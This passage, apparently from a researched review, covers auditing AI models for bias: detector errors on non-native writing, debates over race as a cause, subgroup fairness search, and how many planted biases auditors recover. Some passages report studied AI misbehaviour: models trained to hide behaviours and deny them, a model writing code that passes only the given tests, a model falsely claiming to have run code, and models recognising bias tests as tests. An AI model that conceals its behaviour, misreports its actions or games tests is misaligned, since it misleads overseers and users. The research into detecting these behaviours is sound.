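Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran the same essays through Plagramme, a newer commercial detector. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, so a large gap remained. But Plagramme's scores barely correlated with how predictable the essays were, and the slight correlation was in the opposite direction from what the 2023 explanation predicts. A weak correlation could hide an effect limited to the most predictable essays. Still, the 2023 explanation doesn't seem to apply to this detector, and nobody has established what explains its errors.

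The explanation also doesn't hold for Czech. Al Ali and colleagues found that essays by learners of Czech were less predictable than essays by native-speaking pupils. They suggest that a learner's limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, while spelling and grammar mistakes make it less so. Czech words have many endings to get wrong, so the mistakes have the larger effect. None of the three kinds of detector they tested was consistently biased against non-native writers.

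One of the researchers' own detectors at first seemed biased against learners. It correctly recognised 71.6% of the native pupils' essays as human but only 52.4% of the learners' essays. The researchers then noticed that the native pupils' files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the figure for native pupils dropped to 42.4%. The original gap had depended on a formatting character, but anyone who stopped at the first comparison might have looked for a linguistic explanation.

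*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers before and after professional editing, to separate the effect of language from those of authorship and topic. The editors were native speakers, and company rules let them use AI only to catch mechanical errors, so the study largely avoids the problem of ChatGPT adding its own wording. The table gives false positive rates for five of the 13 detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT's release.

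| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits made some detectors rate documents as more likely to be AI-written and others rate them as less likely, so no single account of how detectors treat polished English can explain the results. Heavier editing produced larger changes. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes, so it predicts them poorly.

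Park and colleagues suggest that editing may raise the scores from detectors based on word statistics because it makes text more predictable. That would fit the Czech results, since an editor who corrects mistakes removes surprising words. ChatGPT's rewriting made the TOEFL essays less predictable, probably because it introduced less common words. "Better English" therefore covers at least two changes that can push a detector's scores in opposite directions.

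The editing study includes no documents by native writers, so it can't measure the gap between them and non-native writers. The researchers applied the same threshold to every detector, and the rates could be quite different at other thresholds. One of the researchers works for the editing company.

Other evidence suggests that the gap is often smaller than in 2023. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, used essays from American writing assessments, so the groups are more comparable than TOEFL candidates and eighth-graders. One detector classified 77% of English learners' essays as human-written, compared with 85% of other students' essays, and three other detectors had gaps of 2 to 6 points. These figures are approximate because the paper defines its measures loosely. Turnitin, which sells a detector, reports no significant bias in documents that meet its 300-word minimum, but according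 to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company found a significant difference for shorter texts. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, argues that detection is more manageable in standardised tests, where developers know the questions and have many genuine answers to learn from.

Wording was therefore very probably a cause of the 2023 gap, but the explanation is incomplete. In a better experiment, human editors would prepare two new versions of each learner's essay, one with only the vocabulary changed and one with only the grammar corrected. Researchers would measure the perplexity of each version and use results from other essays to predict how often each detector would flag it. Perplexity would be a good explanation for a detector if the predictions held for both kinds of edit, but not if two versions with the same perplexity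 had different false positive rates.

### The argument that race cannot be isolated

An editor can change someone's wording without changing their first language. If the proposed cause of a bias is race or sex, the equivalent test would change a person's race or sex and leave everything else alone. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is impossible in principle as well as in practice. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, who disagree with them, set out the argument roughly as follows:

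1. Direct racial discrimination against a person occurs only if her race causes others to treat her worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular, which means that an intervention can change race separately from the model's other variables.
3. Race is socially constructed, so its effects are not modular.
4. Therefore causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

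The causal definition of discrimination is common in law and social science. The US Supreme Court, for example, has described its test for sex discrimination as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) uses the Berkeley admissions case to explain modularity. The usual causal diagram has arrows from sex to department choice, from sex to admission, and from department choice to admission. To separate the direct effect of sex from its effect through department choice, an analyst has to imagine, for example, sending every applicant to the mathematics department while the admissions committee responds to sex as before. This makes sense only if the diagram is modular, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others.

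Some pairs of variables clearly fail this condition. Nobody can change an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson, because crimson is a shade of red. It would be a mistake to draw a causal arrow from colour to shade and try to measure the effect.

According to social constructionists, race is related to many other features in a similar way. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created the racial categories that Americans now take for granted. Skin colour or a name marks someone as belonging to a category, which affects how others interpret everything else they know about that person. Two candidates therefore can't be identical in every relevant way except race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann similarly argue that much of what causal diagrams treat as an effect of sex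 is part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society.

Kohler-Hausmann also regards discrimination as a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. On this view, nobody can identify discrimination from cause and effect alone. Identifying it also requires an account of what the racial categories mean and a moral theory of how people in them ought to be treated. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that racial discrimination exists, and so rejects the causal definition in the first premise.

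The argument depends on a strong form of social constructivism, in which social facts such as names, degrees and neighbourhoods are part of race itself. Some constructivists think instead that society determines which differences matter but that a person's race consists only of appearance and ancestry. On that view, these social facts are separate from race, so a causal model could include them and the modularity problem would not arise.

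### Perceptions and signals of race

One reply, which James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011, is to study the perception of race instead of race itself. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race, but can change what an employer believes about it by putting a different name on the application.

In response, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) ask in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* what perceiving someone's race includes. They cite experiments in which names associated with Black Americans led people to form beliefs about income and criminal record. In another study, people were more likely to see a push as violent if a Black person did it. If these beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black, a researcher who holds perceived income constant removes part of the effect she set out to measure.

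They illustrate this with an imaginary society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. In one version she has warts and a pointy hat, and in the other she has neither. The anthropologist records whether the viewers scream. Viewers may have seen a witch and an ordinary woman perform the same action, or they may have seen a witch casting a spell and a woman talking to herself. The number of screams is the same under both descriptions, but the action stays constant only under the first.

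This objection is partly empirical, because researchers can ask people what a name leads them to believe. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept this and also accept that tests for discrimination are possible. They want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires.

Mossé and colleagues describe a different reply, which the philosopher Naftali Weinberger offered in 2022. Weinberger treats a name as a signal of race, meaning an effect of race that other people can observe. Changing the name then reveals the effect of race along one path, and modularity still holds because the signal isn't part of race. Mossé and colleagues object that universities, social class and everything else that might be part of race would have to count as signals too. That would leave little more to race than appearance and ancestry, so the reply rejects strong constructivism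 rather than reconciling it with causal models.

### Causal abstraction and the bird that pecks at red

Mossé and colleagues accept strong constructivism for the sake of argument but deny that race and its components have to appear in the same causal model. Their example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, we can say it pecked because the object was crimson or because the object was red. The first explanation belongs to a causal model with precise shades, and the second to one with broad colours.

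A rule called an alignment connects the two models. Here it translates crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue. The model with broad colours is a causal abstraction of the other one if changing the shade and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. For red, this requires:

P(peck | do(crimson)) = P(peck | do(scarlet)) = P(peck | do(red))

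The notation do(crimson) means that someone sets the shade to crimson. Suppose instead that the bird pecked at 90% of scarlet objects and 20% of crimson ones. Its response to a red object would then depend on the shade, so "red" would be a poor variable for explaining its behaviour.

On this account, race is like the broad colour. It summarises appearance, ancestry, names, education and other features, and an alignment maps combinations of these features to races. Changing someone's race always means changing some of these features, just as changing the broad colour means changing the shade. Modularity has to hold within each model but not between models, so the second premise no longer rules out race as a cause.

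A résumé experiment with two names then measures an effect of race if

P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2))

This equation may be false. Replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, changes the race an employer is likely to infer, as replacing Greg with Jamal does, but the two changes could have very different effects. Mossé and colleagues say that the equation needs to hold only approximately, and that whether race works well enough as a summary is largely an empirical question, which they don't claim to have answered. They show that "race caused this" can be a coherent claim even if race is socially constructed, without showing that any particular experiment supports it.

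AI models make this easier to investigate, because an auditor can run the same model on thousands of edited applications. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, models favoured Black applicants whether a name or a college signalled their race, which is some evidence that the signals work similarly. A fuller test would compare effect sizes across many names, colleges, clubs and neighbourhoods. If they were similar, "race" would be a good summary of what the model responds to. If Black-associated names raised acceptance by 5 points and Black-associated neighbourhoods lowered it by 3, the auditor should report them separately.

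### Choosing what to hold fixed

People who agree that race and sex can be causes may still disagree about what should stay the same when imagining a change in either. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. The majority kept the sex of the people he was attracted to the same. They reasoned that a woman attracted to men would have kept the job, so the firing was sex discrimination. The dissenters instead kept his being gay the same, and replied that a woman attracted to women would have been fired too. More data about the employer would not have settled which comparison was right.

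Mossé and colleagues also distinguish two meanings an explanation can have, using the example of a child called Oona who isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". This could mean that she would be allowed to watch it if she were an adult, or that she would be allowed to if society had different rules about what children may see. Mossé and colleagues argue that the second kind of explanation is causal, which some critics of causal models deny, but that the cause is the norms that define the category rather than the individual's membership of it. An audit that edits applications tests only the first kind of claim.

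*Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena* (Hu, 2026), a rough workshop draft, argues that researchers can't measure racial discrimination without making moral judgements. Many define discrimination as the effect of race when everything else stays the same. But race always affects a decision through some intermediate step, such as an employer's distrust. If "everything else" includes all such steps, no effect remains, and the definition implies that discrimination never occurs. If it doesn't, researchers need a reason to hold some steps fixed and not others.

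According to Hu, that reason will be partly moral. Suppose a company hires mostly through referrals from employees, whose social circles are racially segregated. An analyst could treat referrals as one of the ways race affects hiring, or as a separate factor to control for. Hu thinks the choice reflects a view about which sources of inequality matter and who is responsible for them, and that analysts often can't choose between the two models from the data alone. Experts who make such choices can therefore have more influence over what counts as discrimination than the public realises.

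A defender of causal methods could reply that moral judgement affects which question an analyst asks but needn't affect the answer. Once an analyst says that she is holding referrals fixed, people with different politics can check her calculation and should get the same result. Hu replies to a similar point that whether an employer discriminated shouldn't depend on which variables an analyst happened to include. That is a good objection to calling any one result "the" effect of race, but not to reporting each result with what the analyst held fixed. Greiner suggests that judges and ordinary people can debate such choices as well as statisticians can, although Hu doubts that they will often be able to spot the choices.

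### What the dispute changes

Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to their résumés at random, so the gap they found is good evidence that names affected callbacks in Boston and Chicago at that time. That conclusion doesn't depend on modularity or on how race is defined.

The dispute affects what else the result shows. Suppose some employers took the Black-associated names as a sign that an applicant came from a poor family. A researcher who thinks of race as appearance and ancestry might call this a confounder and repeat the experiment with names that suggest the same social class. A strong constructivist might say that the new experiment leaves out part of what employers perceive as race. The two experiments could give different results, and both could be correct because they measure different things.

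An auditor of an AI model can usually avoid taking sides by describing exactly what she changed. She might report that replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" lowered the acceptance rate by 4 points when the rest of the application stayed the same. Others can check that claim, and engineers can act on it. If she instead reported that the model penalises applicants by 4 points for being Black, she would also be assuming that other signals of race would have the same effect.

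That assumption matters even more when an audit finds no effect. A model that treats the names Greg and Jamal alike might still respond to Howard University or to a mostly Black neighbourhood. Mossé and colleagues point out that showing race has no effect would require testing every morally relevant comparison, and people disagree about which ones those are.

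## Whether a model's biases can be characterised completely

An auditor who says she has found all of a model's biases could mean one of three things. She might mean that she has listed every group with an error gap above a stated size. She might mean that she knows every attribute that shifts the model's decisions, including those, such as writing style, that people don't normally use to define groups for comparison. Or she might mean that she has traced the whole mechanism behind one particular bias. A lender could know its model's error rates for every combination of age, sex and district without knowing that the model gives higher scores to applications written in formal English. The lender could also explain that effect fully without knowing what other biases the model has.

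### Checking every combination of attributes

Completeness is easiest to define for groups. Suppose each record has d yes-or-no attributes, and a group is defined by a conjunction of attribute values, such as women over 60. For each attribute, the definition can require "yes", require "no" or leave it out, which gives 3^d combinations. One of these leaves out every attribute and so describes the whole population. That leaves 3^d − 1 groups, or 59,048 for ten attributes.

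Checking one attribute at a time can miss severe disparities. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that accepts only Black men and White women. If all four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) connects this problem to a lawsuit in which five Black women challenged the seniority system at General Motors. The court would not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, and the judge worried about how many protected classes might follow.

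An auditor can't demand equal error rates for every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier has an error rate of 100% on the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that can be defined by a fixed class of rules based on people's attributes, without using the classifier's errors.

The number of groups is less of a statistical problem than it seems. If an auditor has a random sample and compares M groups, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for a group of n people:

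margin = √[ ln(2M / 0.05) / (2n) ]

With at least 95% probability, the observed error rates of all M groups are within their margins of the true rates. For a group of 1,000 people, the margin is 4.3 percentage points if the auditor looks at that group alone and 8.6 points if she looks at 59,048 groups. For a group of 100 people, the margin with 59,048 groups is 27 points. The formula gives wider margins than necessary, especially for error rates near zero, but it shows that small group size is a bigger obstacle than the number of groups.

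Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by giving them less weight. Their test for false positives requires every group to satisfy

share of the population × |group's false positive rate − overall false positive rate| ≤ γ

The share counts only members of the group whose true outcome is negative. If γ is 0.01, a group with a 10% share can differ from the overall rate by up to 10 points. A group with a 1% share can differ by any amount, so a model could pass the test while wrongly flagging all its members.

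### Why finding the worst group can be hard

A computer can check 59,048 groups quickly. But forty attributes give about 12 billion billion groups, so an auditor needs a way to find the worst group without checking each one. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, a well-known problem where the goal is to find a rule, from a given class, that predicts labels at least slightly better than guessing, even if no rule in the class predicts them perfectly.

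The two problems are connected because a group can serve as a prediction rule. Suppose a model flags half of all applicants but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. It must then flag 42.5% of everyone else. Someone who tries to guess the model's decisions by predicting "flagged" for the group and "not flagged" for the rest will be right for 80% of the group and 57.5% of the others, or 62% overall. In general, if a model flags half of all people and a group with share α has a flag rate of 1/2 + β, then

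accuracy of the rule = 1/2 + 2αβ

Conversely, any rule that predicts the flags better than guessing picks out a group with an unusual flag rate. To audit false positives, the auditor applies the same method only to people whose true outcome is negative.

Known results about the difficulty of learning therefore apply to auditing. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can find unfair conjunctions in polynomial time on every possible dataset. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

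Real datasets may be much easier to audit than the worst case. Methods such as logistic regression often learn good rules in practice despite similar hardness results, and a method that learns well on a dataset can also audit it. Kearns and colleagues used simple linear regression as the auditor while training classifiers on data about crime in different communities. In the final classifiers, the auditor detected only small differences in false positive rates across groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected attributes.

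That qualification matters because a failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Anyone can directly check a group that a heuristic finds to have a high error rate, but a heuristic that finds no such group may have missed one. Hsu and colleagues also warn against treating a failed search by optimisation software as proof of fairness, because such software can make numerical errors and wrongly rule out possibilities to save time.

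They looked for cases in which they could guarantee the result of an efficient search. They define each group by giving every attribute a weight and including everyone whose weighted total exceeds a threshold. If the attributes follow a standard normal distribution and each group contains exactly half the population, their algorithm finds a group whose acceptance rate is almost as far from the overall rate as the worst group's. The running time is polynomial for any fixed precision but grows steeply as the required precision increases.

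Hsu and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful result when these groups can be any size, even if the data is normally distributed. Just determining whether an unfair group exists is equally hard. They leave open whether conjunctions allow a better guarantee.

Most audits differ greatly from the efficient case. Sex and disability status are not normally distributed, most groups of interest contain less than half the population, and the algorithm compares acceptance rates instead of error rates. But researchers have developed tests that check whether a dataset has the properties some of these algorithms need, so a guarantee doesn't have to rest on an unchecked assumption about the data.

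### Calibration for a whole class of groups

Instead of listing a model's biases, developers can try to train a model that lacks a certain kind of bias. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed, extends calibration by group to a large class of overlapping groups. For every group S in the class and every score v, it requires that

share of people with the outcome, among members of S with score v ≈ v

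Developers can remove these errors by alternating between auditing and correction. Suppose the audit finds that 30% of women over 60 with a score of 20% default. The algorithm raises those scores to 30%, then keeps searching and correcting until it finds no more errors of this kind. Each correction makes the scores more accurate overall, so the process eventually stops. But every search is an instance of the learning problem described above, so the method is efficient only if the learner is good enough.

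The guarantee covers only groups in the chosen class. A model that is multicalibrated for every combination of age and sex may still be badly calibrated for disabled people if nobody recorded disability. The guarantee also doesn't make error rates equal across groups with different base rates. And it depends on the recorded labels, so it would not have fixed the US healthcare algorithm, which predicted cost instead of need.

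### Attributes outside the search

The text of a loan application has countless properties that might affect a model, such as its tone, length and paragraph order. An auditor can't list them all the way she can list the attributes in her records when she compares groups. An audit will find an influential property only if a person or tool proposes it and the test inputs reveal its effect.

Both conditions limited the audits described earlier. The pipeline for finding unverbalised biases could easily miss a property that none of its 30 sample applications had, and Karvonen and Marks's short prompts hid most of the bias in their hiring models.

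Some test inputs can't reveal a preference. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent language models to rank four applications that were identical except for a name suggesting the applicant's race. The instructions allowed ties, and the models always ranked the four equally, as they did when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the researchers asked in an open question what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to vary the quality of the applications as well.

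In the same study, candidates who were listed first gained 0.11 of a position in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any of the demographic effects. An auditor who looked only for demographic biases, such as those about race and sex, would not have measured it.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that depends less on the test inputs. The researchers train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small fraction of its trainable weights change. A model that already tends towards the behaviour should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. To measure this, they divide the strength of the behaviour after limited training by its strength after training with all the trainable weights.

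They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. Other researchers had used a large search over prompts to show that the model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When only 5% of the trainable weights could change, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which the prompt search had not found.

The auditor needs to suspect the behaviour and prepare examples, but she doesn't need to know which prompts trigger it. Kane and colleagues did not test the method on racial or gender bias, or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

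### Using sparse autoencoders to propose attributes

Sparse autoencoders could help find attributes that nobody suspects, because they need no list of concepts in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is where they are most useful. Simpler methods don't reveal which concepts to look for, but they often work better when researchers already know what concept they want to detect or steer. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the model's ordinary activations.

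In a study of news headlines, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of texts, selected the features that predicted how much engagement a headline received, and used a language model to describe those features in words. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried. Peng and colleagues suggest that auditors could use sparse autoencoders to find a wider range of features that affect decisions such as hiring. An auditor could, for instance, select the features that predict whether a model accepts or rejects an applicant.

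Searching an autoencoder's features is a good way to generate hypotheses because the auditor can check them without the autoencoder. If a feature seems to represent military service, she can label the applications that mention it, see whether the label predicts rejection, and then run a matched-pair test. These checks can show that a hypothesis is wrong, but they don't reveal influential concepts that the search missed. An autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so an influential concept may have no feature of its own. That may be why Tripathy and Buckmann found no race feature in their mortgage experiment. The search will also miss concepts that don't appear in any of the texts.

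### How many planted biases auditors find

Nobody has a full list of a real model's biases, so researchers can't directly measure what fraction of them an audit found. They can instead plant biases in a model and count how many the auditors recover.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) did this for methods that search images for slices. They trained classifiers to detect squares in simple synthetic pictures, and mislabelled every training picture of certain kinds so that the classifiers would fail on them. Each classifier had one to three of these planted slices. A search could return up to ten sets of images, and a set counted towards a planted slice if at least 80% of its images belonged to that slice. They counted the slice as found if such sets together covered at least 80% of it.

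They then repeated the experiment with photographs and relaxed both thresholds to 50%. The table shows the average share of planted slices that each method found.

| Method | Synthetic pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even the best method missed about half of the planted slices in photographs. All the methods did worse when a model had more slices to find, often because they merged several slices into one. Most also did worse on more narrowly defined slices. This is a serious problem for completeness, since the remaining biases are likely to be rare and specific. Plumb and colleagues add that fixing one slice can make a model worse on others, so a repair based on an incomplete search can do harm.

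Results for language models are similar. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. The behaviours included scepticism about AI regulation and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best additional tool, which generated many pieces of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

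Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, which seems to count against the argument that they are good at discovering unknown concepts. But in one set of models, they helped the agent find the models' scepticism about AI laws in 8 of 16 investigations, compared with 1 of 16 without them. In another case, they provided the right clue, features about the format of programming problems, but the agent still failed to work out that the model was writing code that passed only the given tests.

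These success rates are generous because an attempt counts as successful even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong. Someone auditing a real model would have to test all ten without knowing whether any was right.

Narrow preferences are also easy to miss. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted a preference for owls in one model and for the soft drink Fanta in another. They chose versions that showed the preference when asked about animals or drinks but hardly ever mentioned it otherwise. Two auditing agents found the preferences in 13% to 37% of sessions. The researchers then trained a small add-on for the original, unbiased model to imitate the biased one. This exaggerated the preference, and the agents found it in 30% to 100% of sessions. The method requires access to the model from before the bias appeared.

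Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted demographic biases in medical models. The models tended to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent audited 163 versions of these models and was best at identifying the racial bias and worst at identifying the age bias. Tools that examined the models' internals all helped the agent identify the racial bias, but one of them, steering towards honesty, made it worse at identifying the age bias.

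The researchers gave the agent an unusual advantage by first showing it ten answers affected by the bias. Even so, its success without the internal tools correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. An audit is therefore likely to miss biases that a model leaves out of its reasoning.

These recovery rates can be used to estimate how many biases remain only if natural biases are as easy to find as planted ones. On that assumption, an audit that finds 6 of 10 planted biases and 12 natural ones would suggest that the model has about 20 natural biases, 8 of them still unknown. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to have one specific behaviour may change only a small, recognisable part of it, while natural biases may be spread more widely. If so, natural biases would be harder to find, and more than 8 would remain unknown.

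### What an explanation leaves over

A complete explanation of one bias would account for all of its effect. To see how close an explanation comes, an auditor can remove the parts of the network that it names and measure what is left:

remainder = gap after the edit / gap before the edit

If the acceptance rates of two groups differ by 12 points before a model is edited and 3 points after, the remainder is 25% of the original gap. By this measure, removing race features from Ahsan and Wallace's medical model left a remainder of 90% in one test (0.46 / 0.51).

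She can also do the reverse by changing only the parts the explanation names and seeing how much of the gap appears. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model penalises applicants if either their name or their college suggests a certain group, and the penalty is the same when both do. If an explanation mentions only the name, adding such a name to a neutral application will produce the whole penalty, so the explanation will look complete. But removing the name from an application whose college also suggests the group will leave the penalty unchanged, so the same explanation will look useless.

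Averages can hide a remainder too. Suppose changing a name lowers every applicant's score by 10 points, but the explanation predicts a drop of 15 points for half of the applicants and 5 for the rest. The average prediction is exactly right, although the explanation is 5 points out for every applicant. A better measure compares the effects one applicant at a time:

remainder = average of (actual effect − explained effect)² / average of (actual effect)²

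Here it is 25/100, or 25%.

An explanation's remainder can shrink just because the explanation includes more of the network. An explanation that includes the entire network has no remainder, but it doesn't explain anything. A remainder is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the network the explanation includes.

Explanations based on sparse autoencoders have an additional source of error, because the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations may lose part of the bias. Before choosing any features, the auditor should replace the activations with the reconstruction and measure the gap again. If the gap falls from 6 points to 4, even all the features together don't reproduce the original bias, so no subset of them can explain it completely.

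A small remainder on one dataset can become large on another because the mix of inputs changes. If an explanation is wrong by a different amount for each kind of input, then

average remainder = Σ (share of inputs of that kind × remainder for that kind)

Suppose the explanation of a model that scores job applications is exact, except that it misses a 10-point effect in applications that mention a neighbourhood. If 2% of the test applications mention one, the average remainder is 0.2 points. If the employer then adds a question about where people live and 60% of applications mention a neighbourhood, the average remainder rises to 6 points, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

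If no kind of input is more than k times as common in the new data as in the old, the average size of the remainder can grow by at most a factor of k. In this example, k is 30, and the average grows by exactly that factor. But if a kind of input never appeared in the old data, there is no limit, because nobody has measured the remainder for it.

### Claims that an audit can support

An auditor can still make useful claims of completeness if she states what they cover.

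| Claim | What the auditor must also state |
|---|---|
| No group defined by these ten attributes has a false positive rate more than 10 points above the overall rate | The smallest group covered, the margin of error, the source of the labels and the population |
| None of these 50 attributes changes the approval rate by more than 3 points | Where the list came from, how she edited the inputs, the instructions and format, and the smallest effect she could detect |
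| These parts of the network account for 90% of the effect of changing a name | The inputs, how many parts the explanation names, the edits, and how she measured the remainder |

The claim about groups can be the strongest because a computer can check all 59,048 of them. An auditor who wants a margin of 4 points needs about 4,600 people with a negative true outcome in the smallest group, by the earlier formula. If every group's observed false positive rate is then less than 6 points above the overall rate, she can be fairly confident that no true gap exceeds 10 points. If there are too many groups to check and she uses a heuristic search instead, she can say only that the search found no larger gap.

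The claim about attributes covers only those on a list, and no test can extend it to others. It also depends on how small an effect the test could detect. Vohra and Ravikiran explain this unusually clearly. They compared racial and gender groups in hiring, lending and medical triage, asking the models for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests.

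Vohra and Ravikiran then planted disparities in the triage rankings to check what they might have missed. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. An earlier study of charitable aid had found a penalty of 0.067 ranking positions for Asian applicants. After collecting more data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty that large in hiring, but not in lending or triage, where the smallest effects they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions.

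Planting disparities in the rankings tests the statistical analysis, but not whether the prompts would bring out a bias. The study used only names to signal race and gender, and only 12 basic profiles in each domain. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore warn that passing an audit in one format doesn't certify a model for use in another.

The claim about a mechanism applies to the inputs on which the auditor measured the remainder, and to other data only to the extent that it has a similar mix of inputs. If an employer changes its application form, the auditor can compare the new applications with the old ones and measure the remainder again for any kind of application that has become much more common. If the employer retrains the model, the auditor has to repeat the tests for all three claims, because the new model may rely on different attributes and process them in different parts of the network.
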